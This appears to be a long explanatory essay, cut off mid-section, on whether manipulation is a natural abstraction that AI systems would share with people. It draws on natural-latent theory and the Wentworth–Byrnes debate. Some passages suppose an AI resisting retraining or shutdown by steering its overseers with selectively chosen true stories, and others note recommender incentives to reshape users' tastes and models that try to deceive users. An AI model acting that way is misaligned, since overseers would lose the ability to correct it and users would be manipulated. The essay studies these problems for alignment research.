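# Is manipulation a concept that different minds would share?

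## The question and the concepts it uses

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, desires or choices that seems to go wrong in some way without using force. People easily distinguish it from persuasion in everyday cases, but no definition settles the hard ones. For a long time, philosophers mostly discussed it while working on other questions, such as what makes a patient's consent valid or whether advertising tampers with what its audience wants. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have asked whether a system that learns about the world from data would distinguish persuasion from manipulation in the same way people do. The distinction might reflect something real that any capable mind would notice, or it might depend on human values or the habits of one culture. If it depends on those, it might break down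 when an unfamiliar kind of mind has to apply it in an unfamiliar situation.

Suppose an adviser helping with your weekly shopping tells you that the shop is closed today, so you decide to go tomorrow. That is ordinary help. Now suppose the adviser wants you to stop buying sausages and tells you that they cost twice their real price. That is a lie, and hardly anyone would mistake it for honest persuasion. Suppose instead that the adviser tells you true stories about the suffering of pigs, chosen to make you care more about pigs, and you stop buying sausages because you no longer want them.

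People disagree about the pig stories. An animal-welfare campaigner would probably say the adviser had shown you something you ought to have known already. A pig farmer would say it had manipulated you. You might agree with either, and your answer may depend on whether the stories have already affected you.

The examples of the closed shop and the pigs come from Max Harms, an alignment researcher, who used them to defend a stopgap rule for AI systems in the discussion beneath Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). Harms says that news about the shop changes a plan, while the stories change what you value for its own sake. As an example, he describes driving home from work and planning to go through a small town, then taking a detour when he learned that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his route but not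 his values, because he still judged outcomes exactly as before.

This explains well why the closed shop is harmless, but it fails as a general test because the false price also changes only your plan. You care about money and sausages as much as before, and you act on a wrong figure. Asking instead whether the adviser told the truth would rule out the lie but allow the pig stories. So two natural tests give the same result for the closed shop and opposite results for everything else in the example.

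### Persuasion, coercion and the space between them

An influencer tries to change the mind of a target. Influence, in the broad sense, is any effect that the influencer has on the target's beliefs, desires or choices. Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the target can assess. Coercion changes the target's options, typically through a threat that makes every alternative to complying unacceptable. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves the person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

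The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that fall somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Irving wants Tonya to choose one option over another, and reasoning with her has failed. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the advantages of his preferred option, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his. People readily call all of these manipulation, although they have little in common on the surface, since nagging hides nothing and exaggeration need not involve pressure.

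Not everything in the middle counts as manipulation, either. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to create an impression in a way that gives the interviewer little rational basis for a conclusion, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are another doubtful case, since they may frighten a smoker who learns no new fact from them. Appealing to feeling therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make an influence manipulative.

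Accuracy doesn't rule out manipulation, either. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that 10% of patients die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to choose one. Is it manipulation if the surgeon picks the wording that will lead patients to the choice the surgeon thinks best? The pig stories raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the adviser influences the target by choosing which stories to tell, and the target sees only those.

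The word "manipulation" also usually implies disapproval, so two different disputes can look like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question (which forms of influence are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is, many people would agree with his critics that he manipulates her but think he is right to do so. With the pig stories, it is much harder to tell which question people disagree about. Someone who thinks that everybody should care more about pigs may decline to call the stories manipulative for that very reason, so that their answer to the evaluation question determines their answer to the identification question.

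A learner (any system, human or artificial, that builds a model of its surroundings from data) could in principle identify manipulation without sharing anyone's morals if the facts of the case settle the answer. If the answer depends on a judgement of what is good for the target, the learner also needs that judgement, or at least a model of the people who make it. Philosophers have variously defined manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing the target's reason, and some doubt that any definition will work.

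### Why a different mind might have the same concept

The best reason to expect very different minds to share any concepts comes from cases like temperature. A box of gas contains an enormous number of constantly colliding molecules. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their positions and velocities, so this detail soon becomes useless for predicting anything outside the box. A few quantities remain useful, including the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. From these you can work out the temperature, and so whether the box will burn your hand. A learner that needs to predict how the gas will affect its surroundings therefore has good reason to track temperature and very little reason to track any single molecule. That holds for a human engineer, and it seems to hold for anything else that has to deal with hot gas and can't follow every particle.

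The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. Its chief proponent, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, split it into three sub-claims in a 2021 project to test it. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away can be summarised with far fewer numbers than a full description of the system would need. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth treats the first two as empirical questions. For convergence, he hopes to prove theorems, using experiments to find out which ones are worth proving. Later work on "natural latents" replaces "approximately the same" with formal conditions under which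 one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, uses "far away" to cover conceptual and causal separation as well as distance in space. For example, an atom-by-atom description of a wheel would take more than 10^26 numbers, but you can predict how it will affect the rest of a car from its shape, its rotation and a few other properties. The site stresses that the hypothesis is a very strong claim, since it covers people, aliens and superintelligent machines. It considers the available evidence consistent with the hypothesis, but admits that there are few distinct kinds of mind to examine and no good technical definition to examine them with.

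The hypothesis predicts that minds that need to reason about snow will form much the same concept of it. It doesn't require every mind to use every natural abstraction. People on an equatorial island who have never encountered snow have no use for the concept, but this isn't evidence against snow being a natural abstraction.

Manipulation is less likely than snow or temperature to be a concept that different minds would share. To apply it, you have to know something about what the target wanted beforehand, what the influencer was trying to do, and perhaps what a fair approach would have been. AISafety.info gives ancient Athenian virtue ethics as an example of something unlikely to be a natural abstraction, because it is one particular conception of value among many. It also says that niceness or corrigibility might be natural abstractions, "if we are lucky". Much of the disagreement about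 manipulation is over whether it is more like temperature or more like Athenian virtue ethics.

### Four questions that people run together

To ask whether an AI system "has the concept" of manipulation is to ask at least four things, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the system can predict what people call manipulation. A language model can be expected to learn this whatever the truth about natural abstractions, because it is trained to predict human writing, which is full of accusations and denials of manipulation. But it could predict every case correctly without using the concept itself, just as an anthropologist could learn which foods a community considers unclean without sorting her own food that way.

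Whether the learner uses the boundary in its own model of the world is a separate question. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth distinguishes abstraction, which he takes to be mostly about the structure of the world, from the internal organisation of the systems that model it. He separates them because the interesting claim is that the internal organisation comes to reflect the external structure, and that claim would be empty if the two were the same by definition. In the adviser example, the test would be whether a learner uses the boundary when nobody has asked about the word. It might use the boundary to predict whether you will feel betrayed when you discover how the adviser chose the stories, or whether you will ever ask the adviser for advice again.

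Two minds might also extend the concept differently to new cases. Suppose a learner sees only examples of manipulation that involve lies. It could adopt the rule "manipulation is deception", agree with people on all of those examples, and then disagree with them about the pig stories. Another learner might infer a rule about exploiting weakness from the same examples. Their agreement on those examples would not reveal that they had learned different rules. The worry grows as cases become less familiar, and an AI adviser with a detailed model of your psychology is already fairly different from the cases that shaped how people use the word.

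Finally, a learner may or may not be motivated to respect the boundary. A competent con artist has to know what his victims would call manipulation so that he can avoid making them suspicious. Byrnes observes that people who become good at predicting how to change what others want generally make full use of the skill, and think of what they do as inspiration or charismatic leadership.

Whether different minds would share the concept of manipulation depends on prediction, use and extension. Motivation is a separate problem, so a favourable answer on those three points would not settle how an AI system would behave. A model that labels conversations as people do has demonstrated prediction, but that result alone is weak evidence about use, extension or motivation.

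### Why alignment researchers need the line to hold

The question matters in practice because of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down without resisting them or steering their decision. The economist Hudson (2025) explains that training instils a goal gradually, and that a system with a partly learned goal will often have an incentive to avoid further changes, since most goals are better served if the system keeps pursuing them. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if it gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

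Byrnes points out that a system trying to stay switched on can either disable the shutdown button or talk its overseer out of wanting to press it. Engineers can at least inspect a button, but persuasion is harder to police and defeats the button's purpose just as thoroughly. This is why Harms, in the *AI Corrigibility Debate*, gives manipulation as an example of what could still go wrong with a system that people are able to shut down.

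A system whose overseers plan to retrain it tomorrow could make the same three moves as the adviser. It might point out an error in the new training data, which they would want to know about. It might lie by overstating the cost of the retraining. Or it might give them a series of true and moving accounts of what earlier versions could do before retraining, chosen to make them reluctant to go ahead. If the overseers count this last move as manipulation and the system counts it as information, the system can obey the instruction "do not manipulate us" as it understands it and still decide whether it is retrained.

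Banning all influence would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out too much that is useful. Byrnes notes that even plain facts can change what a person wants, and he thinks the most important use of very capable AI would be to work out true and unobvious things and explain them to people. To explain something well, a system has to care whether its audience ends up understanding. So the overseers need the system to influence them in some ways but not others, and to distinguish the two roughly as they would. If the boundary is a natural abstraction, this may be fairly easy, because the system might already represent it or might learn it from little data. Otherwise, somebody has to specify the distinction, or keep supplying it by hand, even though people disagree about it.

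There are three main positions on whether different minds would share the concept of manipulation. Wentworth, in a reply to Byrnes, suggests that the boundary of the concept belongs to the structure of the world, because any general intelligence that hands subproblems to its own parts must somehow keep those parts from hacking or manipulating one another. Byrnes suspects that the concept rests on human approval and disapproval together with a mistaken picture of free will, so the better a mind understood people, the less it would find for the concept to refer to. According to the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), learners often arrive at the same abstractions, as sharks and dolphins arrived at the same shape, because they face similar pressures in similar environments, and they may stop agreeing when those change.

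## When two learners are guaranteed to share a concept

Two learners can make identical predictions and still describe the world in different terms. Suppose Alice treats a long run of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob trains a large neural network on them and arrives at the same odds. You couldn't tell from their predictions that only Alice thinks about a die. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous.

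In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains her concept in some form, even though she has never looked inside the model. Their answer is a theorem in probability theory with a short proof. It works very well for coins and gases, and it lets us say fairly precisely what is doubtful about manipulation.

### Mediation and redundancy

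Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they assign probabilities to what they might observe and update them by the rules of probability. Both can observe two parts of their environment, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, written Λ, which is a hidden quantity that the agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice's latent may look nothing like Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that the two agents divide their observations into the same two parts and agree on how probable every combination is:

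P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

They then define two conditions that a latent may satisfy. The first is mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

In words, once you know Λ, seeing one part doesn't help you predict the other, so Λ accounts for everything that the parts have in common. This only has to be true according to the agent's own model. The second condition is redundancy:

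Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Here f₁ and f₂ are functions, so you can work out Λ from either part alone. For instance, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across a photograph of it to the extent that you can tell the colour from any small patch of the picture. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both conditions.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, and you don't know which. Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate batches of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. A batch contains about 200 heads if the bias is 0.2 and about 800 if it is 0.8. If you guess the bias from whichever face came up more often, your chance of being wrong is below 1 in 10^96. Either batch therefore reveals the bias, and the bias is a natural latent for all practical purposes.

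The size of the batches matters a lot. A single flip that lands heads raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 50% to only 80%. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a less technical introduction to the idea, finds that three single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent. You would have to be able to work out the latent from the first flip alone. That flip has only two outcomes, so the latent would have to amount to its result, which you can't work out from the other two flips.

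### The theorem

Suppose Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. Then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. This is because Alice could have obtained her latent from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so the two parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts share, so it must include the information in hers.

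Bob's latent may include much more, such as the day of the week, and he might store the coin's bias in an unfamiliar form. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to the neural network trained on die rolls. If a researcher finds a pattern of activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, that pattern must approximately encode the die's bias. If the pattern is also redundant, the theorem applies in both directions, and the pattern and the bias carry the same information.

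Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice knows only that Bob's latent mediates. Bob could then use X₁ as his latent, since someone who already has the whole first batch of flips learns nothing more about it from the second. He could also use X₂. Alice's concept has to be recoverable from Bob's latent in both cases, so it has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the most general latents for which translation is guaranteed, as long as nothing further constrains Bob.

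The converse assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, as a commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* explains, her "latent" could be a constant, which is easy to recover from anyone's model because it carries no information.

If manipulation fails the test, some possible Bob makes the same predictions as Alice but lacks her concept of it. The actual Bob might still have that concept because of further constraints, such as a limited memory, a brain similar to Alice's, or the same books to learn from.

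Outside toy examples, the conditions hold only approximately, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where 1 bit is your uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you see one part. The mediation error measures how far the parts are from being independent once you know the latent. If you know Bob's latent, your remaining uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

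In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which face was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, mostly because of coins that are very nearly fair. The mediation error is zero, so the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits. Small errors in the two conditions weaken the guarantee only slightly.

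### Trying the test on manipulation

Now replace the coin with an episode in which someone tries to influence someone else, and replace the bias with the label "manipulative" or "not manipulative". The numbers here are invented. Suppose that half of all episodes are manipulative, and that the influencer conceals something important in 70% of those and in 20% of the rest. You observe concealment. The probability that the episode is manipulative is then

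(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 78%

If you observe no concealment, the probability of manipulation falls to about 27%. On average, checking for concealment leaves about 0.81 bits of your initial 1 bit of uncertainty, so this feature doesn't determine the label, and redundancy fails. If your other observation is equally weak, the theorem's bound is at least 1.62 bits. This is more than your initial uncertainty, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

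In real cases, concealment is also an ambiguous sign of manipulation. People who plan a surprise party conceal it, but they aren't necessarily manipulating anyone. The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics is Irving charming Tonya into wanting to please him, which he could do without hiding much.

But one feature of one episode is more like a single flip than a batch of 1,000. Few people would expect to recognise a dog from one feature either. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats "is this a dog?" as a latent over many of the animal's features, including its face, fur, bark and genome. You can leave out most of them and still tell from the rest whether it's a dog.

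Suppose you observe a whole conversation, and each half contains twenty features that are each as informative as concealment and are independent once you know the label. If you call an episode manipulative when at least nine of the twenty are present, you will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Each half then leaves at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the label, which is roughly as good as Carol's coin. So richer observations could restore redundancy, even when every feature is weak.

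But the assumption that the features are independent given the label is hard to believe. Suppose 70% of manipulative episodes are trickery, in which the influencer conceals something throughout, and the other 30% are open pressure, such as nagging. For someone who knows only that an episode is manipulative, the probability of concealment in the second half of the conversation is 70%. Seeing concealment in the first half raises it to 100%. The label doesn't account for everything the two halves share, so mediation fails.

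A variable with the values "trickery", "pressure" and "neither" would do better. If Bob has that variable, he can identify the episodes people call manipulative by merging the first two values. But he could just as well keep all three apart, or merge trickery with the surprise party and call both "secrecy". The theorem gives him the finer distinctions, but no reason to group them as we do.

The choice of features causes a similar problem. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that anyone who knows to look at fur and barking must already have some idea of what a dog is. The reply is that the choice hardly matters for dogs, because you find much the same cluster of animals whichever reasonable features you start from. The choice seems to matter a lot for the adviser who wants you to stop buying sausages, because sorting the adviser's moves by truth produces different clusters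 than sorting them by their effect on your values.

Observing the influencer's plans as well as the conversation may not make the label redundant. A friend might tell you the pig stories because they moved her, while the adviser might tell you the same stories in the same words because it predicted that those, out of a thousand candidates, would work on you. If that difference decides the label, you can determine the label from the plans but not from the conversation, so it isn't redundant across the two. Including the plans in both observations would satisfy the condition, but only by putting the answer in each one.

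Some disagreements would remain after any amount of observation. The campaigner and the pig farmer can read the same transcript and the same plans and still label the episode differently. Each may be applying a clear rule, so that either half of a long enough record would be enough to work out what label each would give. In that case both rules are redundant, and the theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains enough information to recover both. But the theorem doesn't determine which of the two is the boundary of manipulation.

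### When one learner predicts people much better

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. This is reasonable for a coin, since nobody can predict a flip much better than the coin's bias allows, but much less reasonable for people. Suppose you give the pig stories a 40% chance of changing a particular shopper's diet, while a system with a detailed model of that shopper gives them 95%. You and the system disagree about the observables, so the proof doesn't apply.

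Roughly equal predictions don't guarantee roughly equal concepts, according to an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Wentworth and Lorell prove robustness for mediation and redundancy, but it doesn't always extend to the assumption that the two learners' predictions agree. In the online discussion of their paper, the authors' side acknowledges this but says that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff's work, which measures information by the lengths of computer programs, doesn't have the problem.

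*Why Care About Natural Latents?* allows the agents to learn from different sources and to disagree about other things, as long as they agree about the part of the world over which the latent is defined. For example, an AI system and its overseers might make much the same predictions about whether a customer who discovers a lie about the price will complain. They could then share concepts that are natural over episodes of that kind.

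The cases that matter most for corrigibility are those in which the system foresees the effect of its words and the overseers don't. Byrnes expects better prediction to dissolve the concept of manipulation altogether. The mathematics doesn't imply this, but it also doesn't guarantee that the concept will survive in those cases.

Another comment beneath *Natural Latents* raises a difficulty that would remain even if both learners made the same predictions. People often care about things that ordinary sensor data doesn't come close to determining. Whether the adviser respected your judgement could easily be one of them, because two advisers might produce the same recording and the same shopping list even if only one of them respected it.

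### The word is part of the data

Language models learn from writing that includes both episodes of manipulation and people's accusations of it. If that writing were split at random into two large batches, someone could probably learn quite accurately from either batch how people use the word. Once they knew the usage, they could learn little more about the second batch from the first. So "what people call manipulation" may pass the test about as well as the coin does, even if "manipulation" fails it.

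*Natural Latents: The Concepts* makes a similar argument about laws. People choose their laws and could choose others. But many people, police officers and courts act on the same laws, so an alien who studied these people and organised its model around natural latents would have to include their laws. The alien could change the laws only by changing the behaviour of many people, not by looking at the data differently. The post checks only redundancy for this example. It leaves out mediation because, for something as abstract as a law, you would first have to condition on many lower-level facts. Checking mediation for manipulation would presumably require the same step.

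On this argument, a social convention can be a natural abstraction for anyone who needs to predict the people who follow it. This helps with labelling, but it doesn't show that anything beyond the convention separates manipulative episodes from others. A learner that had watched millions of conversations without encountering the word "manipulation", or complaints about being manipulated, might never group nagging with exaggeration.

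One argument that people form categories before learning the words for them is that they can usually work out what "dog" means after someone has pointed at between one and five dogs. A learner with no prior categories, which had to consider every possible way of sorting one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, would need something like 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. So people must do nearly all the work of finding the category before they hear the word. If people could learn "manipulation" from a handful of cases and then apply it to new cases as others do, that would be similar evidence that they had the category before the word. A language model's fluency with the word is much weaker evidence, because the model was trained on far more than a handful of examples.

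Someone replying on the authors' side in the online discussion wrote, more bluntly, that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence.

Successful translation also doesn't determine what a system is motivated to do. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes tracking "quoted human concepts," which is all a con artist needs to do, from building a system's goals out of them.

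### What people value and the values themselves

In an online exchange about his hypothesis, Wentworth distinguished the things people value from human values themselves. The things people value include friends and trees, which people cared about long before they knew anything about the particles that make them up. He put a probability of at least 85% on both his hypothesis being true and such things being natural abstractions. He was less certain that human values are natural abstractions, mainly because of arguments that values can differ widely between distant cultures.

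*Convergence of abstractions*, a short overview of research on the subject, draws a similar contrast. People tend to share the concepts "cat" and "pain", but they seem to disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given situation. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, and others may come from different goals.

Parts of manipulation seem to fall on each side of Wentworth's distinction. To predict people, a learner would have to represent things like false beliefs, concealed plans and changes in what someone wants, whatever it thought of them. Different learners could plausibly share these concepts, just as they could share the concept of a tree. The judgement that a combination of them is wrong is closer to a value. The campaigner and the farmer have all the same component concepts but disagree about which combinations are wrong, so I guess that the components are much more likely to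 be natural abstractions than the boundary people draw around them.

That guess would be wrong if goodness were a natural abstraction. The AI researcher known as Davidad defends this view in *Dialogue*, a published conversation with a sceptic. He believes that leading language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If so, a learner might find even the evaluative part of the concept of manipulation without copying anyone's moral judgments. The sceptic replies that neither people nor language models have discovered any such abstraction, and that human morals fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

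Davidad says that talking to language models about the question over the previous year restored his confidence, though he grants that the models still often try to deceive their users. These conversations are weak evidence that any mind would find the same boundary, because the models had already learned from human moral writing.

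## The case that any capable learner would find the boundary

Davidad thinks different minds would share a concept of manipulation because they would share an idea of goodness. Wentworth's argument doesn't involve goodness. In the discussion beneath *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he suggests that a capable mind would need something like that concept for internal use, even if it never dealt with anyone else.

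This question matters a lot for alignment. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, that an advanced AI may think in concepts so alien that nearly every technical plan for aligning it fails. Wentworth says one of Yudkowsky's few remaining hopes is that corrigibility is natural enough to translate into the AI's concepts anyway.

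### A mind that hands problems to itself

Wentworth first asks why general intelligence exists, rather than just a collection of tricks for particular tasks. The best explanation he knows is that problems break down into subproblems and goals into subgoals. A mind could therefore use one general problem-solver repeatedly, with each instance passing parts of its problem to further instances.

Suppose such a mind is planning a dinner party, with one instance working on the menu and another on the seating. The menu instance might produce a better menu if it overwrote the other's goal so that both worked on the food, but then neither would plan the seating. A mind whose parts kept doing this couldn't carry out any complicated plan, so Wentworth concludes that something must stop the parts from hacking or manipulating each other.

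He expects that very capable AI is possible and will solve this problem somehow. More speculatively, he guesses that many minds would converge on a natural solution, and that people may already use it without being able to describe it. Manipulation would then have what he calls a True Name, a precise definition that still fits when a system optimises hard against it. But he admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives a reason to expect a definition without supplying one.

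Byrnes doubts that human minds have parts of this kind. He imagines that you want to look nice when you go out in ten minutes, but the wool sweater you plan to wear is still wet. The part of your mind working on the sweater finds that only the hottest dryer setting would dry it in time, and that this would shrink it. Byrnes asks why that part doesn't resolve the conflict by deleting your goal of looking nice. He answers that planning is more like looking at a large painting, where you see only one patch sharply at a time but interpret it in the context of the rest. Looking nice stays at the back of your mind while you think about the dryer, and it takes priority because it is the only thing you actually care about here.

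Wentworth replied that the sweater-drying part has no reason to delete the other goal, because that wouldn't dry the sweater. It would try to take over more of your attention, and looking nice would suffer as a side effect. He says this does happen to people. They get caught up in a subgoal, forget what it was for, and do things that don't help with the original goal. They also overlook inconsistencies in a big painting while studying a detail.

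This is a good reply to Byrnes, but it weakens Wentworth's own argument. If people often lose sight of their purpose and still manage most of their lives, then general intelligence can tolerate a fair amount of interference between its parts. Byrnes attributes this tolerance to learning. Someone who shrinks the sweater notices the mistake, feels bad about it and does better next time. This works well enough in familiar situations. The only lesson he draws for AI is that a system should keep its overseers' wishes in the background, drop ideas that would bother them, and learn from its lapses. A system could do all this without a definition of manipulation.

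Another commenter objects that brains turn most of their capacity to one subgoal at a time rather than handing subgoals to separate parts, and that the same rewards shape the work on that subgoal and on everything else. But Wentworth's problem may not require parts that run side by side. A further commenter points out that someone who needs to buy food might tie a string around their finger as a reminder, but wouldn't seriously consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more. Both plans work by influencing a later self. The commenter grants that people reject the second because they dislike vomiting and think it unhealthy, but holds that we still need to explain why a mind busy with one problem goes on respecting everything else it cares about.

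### How a mind might keep its parts in order

Even if every capable mind has to solve this problem, it might do so without representing manipulation. One commenter suggests that a mind could limit the actions it considers for each subproblem. When you plan a trip to the shop, the available actions include "turn left at the light" but not "brainwash myself to want only going to the store", so you never have to recognise brainwashing as a bad plan. Another commenter suggests that a mind prevents manipulation among its parts by no longer using any part with a record of damaging others. A learner that used either method could be free of internal manipulation and still have no concept of manipulation to apply to how it treats people.

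A third suggestion supports Wentworth's case better. A problem-solver that discovers a way to overwrite others might first protect itself and its descendants against the same trick. Crude tricks would gradually stop working, and the remaining attempts at influence would look more like ordinary argument, with evidence, rival explanations and open disagreement. But a general reasoner that noticed that evidence could change its mind would have no reason to prevent this.

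This suggests a test that mentions no human values. An influence is manipulative if a general reasoner that understood its own susceptibility to it would remove that susceptibility. By this test, the adviser's news that the shop is closed is clearly not manipulative, since any reasoner would want to stay open to news like that. The false price is manipulative as long as the reasoner has some way to detect lies, which the commenter assumes it does.

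The pig stories are a harder case. The part of a mind that handles the seating should ignore any story, even a true and moving one, that would make it care about the menu instead. Its goal comes from a larger plan, so any change to that goal that isn't part of the plan is a fault. But no larger plan determines how much you should care about pigs, and you may want to remain someone whom such stories can move.

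Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that wants only paperclips. It will resist any change to its goal simply because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. But people are still working out what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they are partly objecting to how someone else has interfered with that process. A mind could therefore have a flawless rule for protecting its own subgoals and still lack the concept of manipulation that people apply to one another. Wentworth's argument makes it fairly plausible that capable minds would share some idea of interference with a goal. That idea covers the lie about the price, but it doesn't clearly apply when the target's goals are unsettled.

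### Definitions that mention no human values

If Wentworth is right that there is something to define, other people may already have come close to defining it. The same discussion contains several definitions that a learner without morals could try to apply. They all refer to what somebody wants, but such a learner could perhaps identify that too. One commenter notes that in control theory, a system controls for a quantity if it pushes an error signal towards zero, as a thermostat does with temperature.

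The table applies four definitions to the three things the adviser might tell you.

| Manipulation is influence that... | The shop is closed | Sausages cost twice their real price | True stories about pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the target false beliefs that serve the influencer | No | Yes | Only if the selection misleads |
| benefits the influencer at the target's expense | No | Only if giving up sausages is bad for you | Only if giving up sausages is bad for you |
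| leaves the target less able to get what it wants | No | Yes | No |
| aims at what the target ends up wanting or deciding | No | Yes | Yes |

The first definition comes from a commenter who argues that you can describe manipulation by deception without any mysterious ideas about the will. One party tells another falsehoods or partial truths, and the other predictably forms false beliefs, then acts on them in a way that serves the first party. Any learner that models beliefs could recognise this pattern. But bluffing in poker also fits it, and the other players would be unlikely to call that manipulation. Byrnes replied that the commenter's example seems manipulative mostly because one party is steering the other's desires and because an onlooker who sympathised with the victim would think it bad.

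The definition also misses cases. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. You might come away with a false idea of the danger, and then the definition still applies. But another commenter argues that an influencer can probably steer people who are already mistaken, or undecided about what they want, while only making their beliefs more accurate. The pig stories are an example of this if they are typical of how farms treat pigs.

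A commenter called k polym deals with the gap by separating predictions from preferences, much as Harms separates plans from values. An adviser is giving counsel if it honestly describes how it expects each plan to turn out, and manipulating if it distorts its forecasts to get a particular choice. If the adviser wants to change what you like, it also needs your explicit consent. k polym would probably agree to be changed to enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked first.

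A learner could check whether somebody has consented even if it shared nobody's morals. Under a consent rule, the adviser should ask before it tells you stories that may change how you feel about pigs. But friends, novels and films change people's preferences all the time without asking, and most people don't mind. Consent doesn't always settle the matter, either. Another participant in the discussion observes that a fair number of people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated by the coach or therapist.

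### Whose interests and whose power

The second definition in the table depends on who benefits, not on beliefs. The commenter who defends it argues that people's ideas about manipulation evolved to track whose attempts at reproductive success were working, and for whom. On this view, persuading me to do something is counsel if it is good for me, even if it is also good for you; manipulation if it is good for you and bad for me; and stupidity if it is bad for both of us. The commenter concludes that the concept is quite precise once you know what it is for, and that engineers could use it to guide an AI.

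This would explain why people care so much about the difference, but it gives strange results if you apply it literally. A doctor who is paid for an appointment and truthfully explains contraception may reduce the patient's reproductive success while improving her own, which would make the explanation manipulative. An AI adviser has no reproductive success to improve, so it could never manipulate anyone in this sense. You could replace reproductive success with wellbeing, but then the learner has to know what is good for people. The lie about the price of sausages would also count as counsel if you really are better off without them.

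The third definition replaces benefit with power. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that much of what people value derives from the simple principle of empowerment. Empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to bring about whatever it might turn out to want. If so, different minds should find the concept easily. Cannell thinks powerful AI systems will probably have a notion of their own empowerment, because learning to control your surroundings is useful for almost any long-term goal. An AI could then help people by increasing their empowerment, and manipulation would presumably be influence that reduces it.

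The results for the closed shop and the false price are as you would expect, since accurate information helps you get what you want and a wrong figure gets in the way. The pig stories don't register because they remove only your desire for the sausages. Your options are the same as before, since the sausages are still on the shelf and you can still afford them.

Byrnes finds a similar gap in Abram Demski's notion of Vingean agency, on which you recognise an agent by being able to predict where it will end up better than how it will get there. If an AI brainwashed you into wanting to make as many paperclips as possible, and you went about it cleverly, you would still be an agent in this sense.

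In the discussion, Cannell himself says that being empowered is different from not being manipulated. The two tend to go together, but manipulating people could be an AI's best way to maximise their empowerment. He compares this to the relationship between parents and children, and thinks any approach to alignment will face the same trade-off. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive the boundary from empowerment, since maximising empowerment would sometimes mean crossing it.

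### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues review existing definitions of manipulation and identify four axes along which the definitions vary: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They describe difficulties with all four. The first three seem usable by a learner without morals.

An AI system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward. They then look for a path from a decision to the reward that runs through a person's beliefs or desires. For example, a recommender that earns rewards over many rounds has an incentive to change its users' tastes so that later rewards are easier to get. If the adviser earns a reward whenever you leave the shop without sausages, it has an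 incentive both to lie about the price and to tell you the stories.

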